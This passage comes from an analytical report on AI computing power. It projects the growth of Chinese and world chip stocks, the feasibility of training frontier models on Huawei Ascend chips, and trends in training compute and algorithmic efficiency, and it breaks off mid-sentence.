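The totals in the projection below are this report's own calculations, based on Epoch AI's production forecasts and this report's assumptions.

The estimate of world output starts with Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to make 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. Growth at a constant rate between those years would mean about 48 million in 2027. Google, AMD and Amazon together add about half of Nvidia's output. According to Voronoi, they shipped 1.42 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Google has kept pace since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output in 2026.

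Together, these companies would make about 35 million H100e in 2026, 72 million in 2027 and 150 million in 2028. The 2026 figure fits the recent trend. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so companies added about 13 million H100e that year. The amount added each year has been growing about 2.5-fold. At that rate, they would add 33 million in 2026.

No comparable forecast covers 2029 and 2030, so the projection holds non-Chinese output at its 2028 level. This assumption is deliberately low and makes China's share look larger.

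The unconditioned pool starts at 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chinese makers add 1.1 million in 2026, and smugglers add 400,000. After that there are three cases:

- **Chinese HBM only.** Smuggling stops, and Chinese makers use only domestic HBM. They produce 600,000 H100e in 2027 and 1.5 million in 2028. Output then doubles each year, slightly faster than the growth Epoch AI thinks CXMT could achieve in HBM capacity.
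- **Continued smuggling.** Smugglers also bring in 280,000 chips a year, as many as in 2025. Each chip is worth 4 H100e in 2027 and 2028 and 9 H100e in 2029 and 2030, as newer Nvidia models reach the black market.
- **Optimistic memory growth.** Smuggling continues, and Chinese makers get twice as much domestic HBM in 2027 and 2028. In 2030 Huawei makes 15 million H100e, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, and other Chinese makers add half as much again. Output in 2029 is 8 million.

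| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 20 million | 56 million | 280 million | 590 million |
| Chinese HBM only | 1.8 million (9%) | 3.3 million (6%) | 5.4 million (1.9%) | 14 million (2.4%) |
| Continued smuggling | 1.8 million (9%) | 3.3 million (6%) | 7.6 million (2.7%) | 22 million (3.7%) |
| Optimistic memory growth | 1.8 million (9%) | 3.3 million (6%) | 9.7 million (3.4%) | 45 million (7.3%) |

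The last percentage allows for the extra Chinese chips, which would bring the world stock to about 610 million.

In the first case, the pool grows eightfold in five years, but its share of world compute falls by almost three-quarters. Most of that drop comes by the end of 2028, when the world has 14 times as much compute as in 2025 and the pool is only three times as large. Chinese output also falls in 2027, once the stockpile of foreign memory runs out.

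Even a 2% share could amount to many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e in December 2025 for all its research, training and services, about as much as the whole unconditioned pool at the time. A pool of 14 million H100e would be eight times as large, though many companies would share it, and a Chinese chip usually does less useful work than its H100e rating suggests.

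In the optimistic case, by contrast, the share rises again after 2028. Chinese makers would produce about 22 million H100e in 2030, or 13% of that year's world output, so their share of the stock would keep rising in the 2030s. Part of this rise comes from assuming that non-Chinese output stays flat after 2028. If it grew by 50% a year instead, the unconditioned share in 2030 would be about 5% in the optimistic case and under 2% in the first case.

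In the second case, the compute smuggled into China grows even though the number of chips does not, because each chip is more powerful. The 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 provided 480,000 H100e, and by 2029 the same number would provide 2.5 million. An enforcement agency could hold the number of chips steady over that period and still see about five times as much compute enter China.

The projection leaves out some ways the pool could grow. If China lawfully bought a million H200s a year from 2027, that would add 4 million H100e by the end of 2030. If Huawei kept making 750,000 chips a year with ordinary memory, its 2026 rate, and they were as powerful as the planned Ascend 960, that would add 3 million. Either would raise the unconditioned share by less than one percentage point.

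A slump in AI investment outside China would matter far more. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that rapid growth is not guaranteed after 2026. If companies outside China kept making 35 million H100e a year through 2030 and the Chinese forecasts did not change, the unconditioned share would be about 7% with Chinese HBM only and 20% with optimistic memory growth. The fall in the share shown in the table therefore depends at least as much on American spending as on Chinese production.

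### Compute outside China

Chinese companies already own some unconditioned compute in clusters outside China. If they own a quarter of the 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted abroad, the unconditioned pool in 2025 was nearly 2.1 million H100e, or 10% of the world's AI computing power.

Huawei may add more through exports. The Straits Times reports that the company is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. Epoch AI has seen no evidence of significant foreign sales of Ascend chips and assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so it has few chips to export.

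Exports of Huawei's chips would not increase the total computing power outside US-aligned suppliers' control, because the projection already counts every chip Huawei makes. But they would let developers in other countries avoid conditions those suppliers place on access to chips. In the optimistic case, a tenth of Huawei's output in 2030 would be 1.5 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

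American chips in other countries are a larger category and harder to classify. If 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, the remaining 18% would be about 10 million H100e at the end of 2026. American cloud companies own some of it and can still cut off their customers. Local companies own much of the rest, often with support from their governments. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia says its sales to such companies come mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

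Suppliers have little direct control over chips they have delivered to those companies, but the host governments could impose safeguards themselves, and the calculations above assume they would. If governments hosting a tenth of this compute refused, the unconditioned pool at the end of 2026 would grow by about 1 million H100e, to 4.3 million.

The same assumption applies to American developers that own their chips, mainly Google. Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly three times the unconditioned pool.

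## Can a frontier model be trained on Chinese chips alone?

Chinese developers can already do very large training runs on Chinese chips alone, but none of these runs has yet produced a model that matched the best of its time. The largest known run produced LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. The run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, probably on some 50,000 chips for a little over a month. By Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0's November successor was three to six months behind Anthropic's Opus models.

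The main drawback of Chinese chips is that developers need more of them. About four of Huawei's latest chips can replace one of Nvidia's best for running a model, but training one takes eight to ten.

### Why training is harder than running a model

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, usually the more expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, or word fragments. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant by fine-tuning it on good examples and using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

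Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating practice answers, which is much like serving users. Separate copies of the model can generate these answers on separate groups of chips. So a developer could truthfully say it used Chinese chips in training even if those chips only generated practice answers.

In pre-training, all the chips work on one model and must exchange results after every step, so one slow or broken machine can delay thousands of others. Epoch AI notes that this communication takes more time as a cluster grows. After a serious failure, engineers have to restart from the last checkpoint and lose the work done since. By contrast, if a chip serving users fails, most of the others keep working.

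Huawei's less mature software makes all of this harder, as Meituan found. *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) reports that the company began adapting its training software to Chinese chips in July 2023, meeting weekly with the chip vendor. On its first cluster of 10,000 chips, the scheduling program failed before training began because the job's memory requirement exceeded the largest integer the program could store.

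Larger clusters brought random bit flips, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A bit flip can corrupt a calculation without stopping it. Engineers can catch these errors more easily if every operation gives exactly the same result each time, but Meituan's first repeatable version of one operation ran 20 to 70 times slower than the standard version, so the team had to redesign it. The team's first complete training run succeeded around the Lunar New Year of 2024, about seven months after the work began.

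A determined team could solve these problems, but Meituan took almost three years to get from the first adaptations to LongCat-2.0. Later developers may need less time if Huawei builds the fixes into its software.

### How many Huawei chips replace one Nvidia chip

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company's 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) checked this four-to-one ratio by comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, which contains the B300 chip.

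| Basis of comparison | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Arithmetic speed on paper | About 5 |
| Text generated for users | About 3 |
| Training | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio is reasonable, even slightly cautious, for running a model, because memory matters most there and is where Huawei comes closest to Nvidia. Training uses the weights on many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed is the main limit. Nvidia has a five-to-one advantage in arithmetic speed, and Huawei also loses more time to communication, failures and restarts during training.

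The analysts estimated the ratios by modelling the two systems, not by training the same AI on both. They used utilisation figures that Huawei reported for its own training runs.

If the ratios are right, a 950DT has a fifth of the GB300's rated speed but does only an eighth to a tenth as much training. Each H100e of Ascend chips would therefore do 0.5 to 0.63 times as much training as an H100e of Nvidia chips. The 1 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would do as much training as 500,000 to 630,000 H100e from Nvidia. Better software could narrow the gap by then.

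### Which models used Chinese chips, and for what

Several developers have reported training on Chinese chips, but some of them used the chips for only part of the work.

| Model | Total parameters | Reported use of Chinese chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | 718 billion | All training | About 6,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Up to 1.6 trillion | Some training, stage not specified | Unknown |
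| DeepSeek V4-Pro, modified by a Huawei-led team | 1.6 trillion | Post-training | About 1,000 |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion | All training | About 50,000 |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | 285 billion | All training | 8,192 |

Huawei has trained its Pangu models on Ascend chips since 2021, when it used 2,048 of them for PanGu-α. It reported 30% utilisation for Pangu Ultra after tuning the system. Huawei designs the chips and writes their software, so other developers would probably have struggled to do better at the time. Because it also sells the chips, it has a reason to publish its best result. Keeping utilisation at 30% would be harder on a cluster eight times as large, like Meituan's.

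DeepSeek had less success, and Tom's Hardware named it among the firms that tried to train on Chinese chips and then went back to Nvidia's. In May 2026, a DeepSeek product manager told investors that developers were using Chinese chips for training only in "selected small experimental settings", according to Tech Buzz China. The remark was wrong about the industry, since Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 a few weeks later, but it may have been right about DeepSeek.

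DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April and said it had optimised the model for Ascends. Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascends. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that Huawei did not specify a training stage in its announcement. They estimate that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve DeepSeek's business customers and run much of its post-training. Everything DeepSeek and Huawei have disclosed is consistent with DeepSeek pre-training the model on Nvidia chips and then refining it partly on Ascends.

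DeepSeek has been more open about running models. On 1 December 2026, it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve them on Ascend chips (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Other developers can now use DeepInfer, but it does not help them with pre-training.

The Shenzhen government separately claimed in June that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is harder than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. This was a real test of Huawei's software on a very large model, but DeepSeek had already done the pre-training. At 30% utilisation and with a quarter of the time lost to failures, 1,000 of these chips would need almost two years for a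 pre-training run the size of LongCat-2.0's.

The evidence for Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, is thinner. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), a survey of models trained on Chinese chips, includes Z.ai's image generator, GLM-Image. Image generators are usually much smaller than leading language models, so GLM-Image is weak evidence about frontier training. A claim that Z.ai trained its language model GLM-5 on Huawei chips is disputed. Its successor, GLM-5.2, came close to the top of global benchmarks in June 2026, but Tech Buzz China credits Meituan with the breakthrough in training on Chinese chips.

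Chinese developers have also used chips from firms other than Huawei. Baidu reportedly trained a key version of its ERNIE 5.1 model on chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin. But a developer can't easily combine these chips with Huawei's Ascends in one large run, because their software, networking and number formats differ. They are more useful for experiments and for serving users, which frees Ascends for the main run.

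Large training runs on Ascends have spread beyond Huawei and Meituan to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company published the weights of its model, Xing4.1-Preview, in November 2026. The model uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, roughly a third as many as LongCat-2.0, so it needs much less compute for the same amount of text.

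### How much compute LongCat-2.0 took

LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many smaller networks, called experts. Its model card lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. Meituan pre-trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens.

Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token. Two of them process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore:

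6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If every token had used all 1.6 trillion parameters, the run would have taken 33 times as much compute. The formula leaves out some of the work, such as relating tokens to one another across a long text, so the run probably took somewhat more compute than this estimate.

The time required depends on the chips and how well they work together:

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × rated operations per second × utilisation × share of time making progress × 86,400)

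Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run took about 33 days on 50,000 chips. They assume 30% utilisation and chips like Huawei's Ascend 910B, which can do roughly 310 trillion 16-bit operations a second. They also assume that training progressed during 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. The 33-day estimate is based on 75%. At 40%, the run would take about 63 days.

Meituan's figures support the shorter time. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that the cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day when running steadily. At that speed, 35 trillion tokens would take less than 35 days, not counting interruptions. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), which summarizes Meituan's technical blog, says that pre-training took more than a month.

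Meituan has not named the chip, but it is very likely one of Huawei's Ascends, because the same launch report mentions HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. Meituan said that each of its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. This fits the Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB. Many observers assumed that Meituan had used the 910C, which has 128 GB. That would also fit if Meituan counted each of the chip's two halves as a separate accelerator, since each half has 64 GB.

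Another way to compare these possibilities is by token rate. Processing 1 trillion tokens a day takes 2.9 × 10²³ operations, or about 67 trillion operations a second for each of 50,000 accelerators.

| If each accelerator was | Rated operations per second | Share of rated speed used |
|---|---|---|
| An Ascend 910B | 310 trillion | 21% |
| Half of an Ascend 910C | 380 trillion | 18% |
| A whole Ascend 910C | 760 trillion | 9% |

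If Meituan used 50,000 whole 910Cs, it used less than a tenth of their rated speed. The other two possibilities are more plausible and also fit the memory limit. In either case, Meituan's utilisation was probably below the 30% that Huawei reported for its much smaller cluster. The number of accelerators is also slightly uncertain. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes the 50,000 to a company statement, but xyzlabs says in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that Meituan's official material gives no total.

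To make up for the weak chips, Meituan split the work among them in six ways. It also grouped up to 48 machines into each "superpod" with fast internal connections, which it said raised pre-training speed by about 30%. The company reported cutting daily failures by more than 70% and raising utilisation 1.5-fold, but did not give the starting figures. It also said the model's errors never grew so out of control that it had to undo part of the run.

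No one outside Meituan has verified these claims about reliability. But the compute, chip count, token rate and memory limit are consistent with one another, and the run produced a working model. The company also had experience with large training runs. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training an earlier model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, using tens of thousands of unnamed accelerators.

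### A training run the size of Kimi K3's

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a better test than LongCat-2.0 of what a leading model would require, although Moonshot seems to have trained it on Nvidia chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion tokens, the same as for LongCat-2.0. They estimate that pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the simple formula gives. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, this estimate and the training times below would double.

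| Chips | Estimated time for the final run |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | About 5 days |

Training on 50,000 950DTs could take 33 to 146 days, depending on utilisation and failures. A developer with no better chips could tolerate even 146 days. The slower chips do more harm during research, because a developer who waits seven weeks for each result learns less in a year than one who waits five days.

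Developers also need compute to test designs and data on smaller models before the final run, which may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute. If the final run uses one-fifth, a K3-sized project would take about eight months on 50,000 950DTs, or four months on 100,000. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips, available for much of a year, could support such a project mostly on Chinese hardware.

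Huawei can probably supply that many, given Epoch AI's median estimate of 320,000 950DTs for 2026. One developer would need between a sixth and a third of them, so only a few developers could attempt a K3-sized project at once.

Nobody has publicly tested the 950DT in a run of this size. It has more memory than the accelerators Meituan used, which should remove the worst bottleneck in the LongCat run. But K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, which may sit on different chips, so the cluster has to move a lot of data. A developer would probably have to design its model around Huawei's memory, network and software, as Meituan did.

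### How close the models have come to the frontier

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 was competitive in programming when it came out. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's two leading Claude models scored higher. According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, LongCat-2.0 trailed GPT-5.5 and Gemini in tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, in some cases by a wide margin.

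Independent tests were less favorable, placing LongCat-2.0 near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and well below the frontier. Chinese chips probably explain only part of the gap. A chip affects how long a calculation takes, but the result should be almost the same on any make of chip. Meituan's engineers found that their chips made smaller numerical errors than they had expected. Meituan also has less experience than the leading laboratories, and better data or methods could have improved the model without more compute.

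LongCat-2.5, which Meituan released on 2 November 2026, is probably the closest that a model trained on Chinese chips has since come to the frontier. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that Meituan trained the model entirely on Chinese hardware and scored it between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several common benchmarks. Anthropic had released those two models in May and July, according to Caixin's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026).

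The gap is probably wider than those dates suggest. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, from a more capable line than Opus, in June. Meituan also chose the tests, and one of those on which LongCat-2.5 beat Opus 5, LongCatClawBench, appears to be Meituan's own. On Terminal Bench, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line, LongCat-2.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but trailed Opus 5, according to 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026). Independent testers had also ranked LongCat-2.0 lower than Meituan's scores suggested.

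LongCat-2.5 may not have needed a second giant pre-training run. It has the same number of total and active parameters as LongCat-2.0, and Meituan describes it as building on that model. Meituan trained it on several trillion more tokens in very long sequences, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. If it started from LongCat-2.0's weights, 3 trillion extra tokens would have added only about a tenth to the original compute, not counting the extra compute needed for long sequences. A developer with one large pre-trained model can therefore keep improving it with much less compute than the original training run used.

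In one test of fine-tuning on long texts, Meituan's new software arrangement processed 86% more data per chip than a standard method. The gain applies only to that kind of training, but it suggests that software can still get more work out of chips already installed.

Other Chinese developers still complain about a lack of compute. On 6 December, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest constraint in building it (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have produced stronger models than Meituan, seemed in mid-2026 to be keeping their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

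DeepSeek may change that with its next model, V5, which it plans to train on Ascends, according to a Chinese press report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs. At the efficiency used in the K3 estimate, 160,000 of these chips could finish a K3-sized run in about 15 days, or complete about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. But DeepSeek will need many of them to serve its users, and no one has reported a training run on even half as many Chinese chips.

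## How much computing power does a frontier model need, and how is that changing?

The largest training runs of 2026 probably used more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times the estimate for Kimi K3, and the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of perhaps three to ten each year, so developers with far less compute keep reaching abilities that the leaders had earlier. The best open-weight model trails the leaders by about three months on general benchmarks.

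### The largest training runs

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have almost certainly followed, but the leading developers no longer publish the details needed to measure them. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model that it identifies as probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is an outsider's guess, but a plausible one. The post's figure is 54 times the estimate for K3 and 130 times LongCat-2.0's total.

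If anything, the guess is below the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record would have risen from Grok 4's level to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. The LessWrong post projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028, which implies slightly less than fourfold growth a year.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before, which together give roughly fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Developers can't lengthen runs indefinitely, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate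 with more chips.

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 30% utilisation, it could complete a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about five weeks. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of that capacity, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Horinger would need more than two years for the same run, allowing for the lower training efficiency of Ascend chips, but it could finish a run the size of K3's in two to three weeks.

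More compute does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not clearly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

### The falling compute cost of a fixed ability

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance fell by almost two-thirds each year.

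*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Ho and colleagues' figure with two others that seem to agree with it: a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). But the threefold estimate is weak support for a claim about training, because it comes from the prices people pay to run models.

Recent estimates that include post-training are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The range is wide because few models have both a known training compute total and scores on tests that stayed useful for years. Comparing a few models over time can give absurd results, in one case 30,000-fold a year. A cleaner comparison is between GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train.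 The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Epoch AI estimates from the difference a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the least compute any model had needed to reach a given score fell 16- to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025. One reader of the LessWrong copy objected that most of this effect comes from two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. In the reader's view, their developers had made up for inefficient methods with extra compute, so later models could easily match them with less.

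The objection is fair when applied to how fast the best methods improve. But a wasteful leader helps a developer trying to catch up, who has to match only the leader's results. Threefold and tenfold are reasonable low and middle values, and the difference between them matters a great deal after a few years. The projection below starts from the LessWrong estimate for 2026 and keeps the rates constant.

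| Year | Largest run, growing fivefold a year | To match the 2026 run, with threefold gains | To match the 2026 run, with tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2027 | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2029 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

A training run slightly larger than LongCat-2.0's could match the best models of 2026 by 2028 with tenfold gains, or by about 2030 with threefold gains.

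*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

Those are costs of running a finished model, and they can fall while training costs rise. For example, a developer can make a small model that is cheap to run but expensive to train by training it on far more text than its size would normally justify. The 13-fold figure is therefore useful for estimating how cheaply someone could use a model with public weights, but it is little help in judging who could train one.

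### What developers spend besides the final run

The FLOP totals above cover only the run that produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on those runs with three companies' total spending on research compute. It could include two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

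| Company | Research compute over a year | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

Developers spend the rest on experiments, failed or unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run when a developer uses it to train a released model, and as research when the developer is only trying out methods.

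The shares are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run from its FLOP, with assumptions about utilisation and chip prices, and because a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total. They are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations.

The small share of compute used for final training runs helps a follower. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI. If final runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total, equivalent to about 87,000 H100s. A rival that somehow knew exactly what to train could have matched those runs with that much compute.

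No rival knows that much, but followers learn a lot from published papers, rumours, departing employees and the behaviour of released models. Just knowing that something is possible saves them from exploring dead ends. If this knowledge were the main influence on budgets, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

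### Who gains from efficiency

It is tempting to conclude that falling costs will erase the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they may not. In their model, a developer's money buys compute, and compute buys performance:

performance = algorithmic efficiency(hardware price performance(investment))

A given training budget buys better model performance over time, which has two effects. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer with a fixed budget, large or small, can also train a better model than before (the performance effect).

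Suppose a new ability, such as finding serious flaws in software, appears only above a certain level of performance. The largest investor reaches it first. A company with a moderate budget reaches it after efficiency improves further, and eventually an individual can too. By then the largest investor has moved on to abilities that nobody else has. Dangerous abilities spread in the same order, which gives governments and leading developers some time to prepare defences before less careful developers catch up.

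The leaders' advantage can shrink if performance hits a ceiling. For example, once a program reads handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, further improvement matters little, and smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues also note that relying on better models for defence may fail, because a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

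The model starts by assuming that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. This understates the leaders' advantage, because in practice they have increased their spending fastest and keep many of their discoveries secret. The assumption that developers can use only what they train themselves overstates that advantage, because one company that publishes its weights removes the compute barrier for everyone else.

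### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small developers may also benefit less than large ones from the same discovery. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce historical efficiency gains by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying their separate effects would predict a factor of 21.7.

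In experiments with models of different sizes, the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, had a much greater advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, in larger runs. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

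| Improvement | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined gain might be only 20-fold. A small laboratory would then have gained less over a decade from better algorithms than from better chips.

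This seriously challenges the idea that efficiency spreads evenly, but the evidence is limited. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved over a year in which training compute barely grew, which is hard to explain if the gains come mainly from scale.

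*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that, because researchers were scaling up, they may have found methods that work better at larger scale. Developers who expected their compute to stay fixed would have looked for different methods.

The leading Chinese developers already train at large scale. K3's estimated total compute is about 1,800 times the 2023 figure that Gundlach and colleagues used, so Moonshot already gets the full benefit of the Transformer. Limited scale would hold such a company back only if newer methods gave much larger gains at 10²⁷ FLOP than at 10²⁵, and their study can't show whether they do because it stops at 2023. Moonshot may have a harder time discovering such methods, because an idea that helps only in huge runs can show little benefit in a small test.

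### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models offer the best public measure of how far other developers trail the leading American companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days these models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI compute, so a shortage of chips can't be the only cause of a lag.

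When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The gap is wider in at least one dangerous field, cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

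Any single number depends on which tests are used. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what was hard when its designers wrote it. They still think the recent progress is real, and that K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Raschka's comparison also covers only released models, so it misses any lead a company has in unreleased ones.

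A lag of months may seem surprising when the leaders have ten or fifty times as much compute. But the follower gains on a fixed target in two ways, because the compute it needs falls while the compute it has grows:

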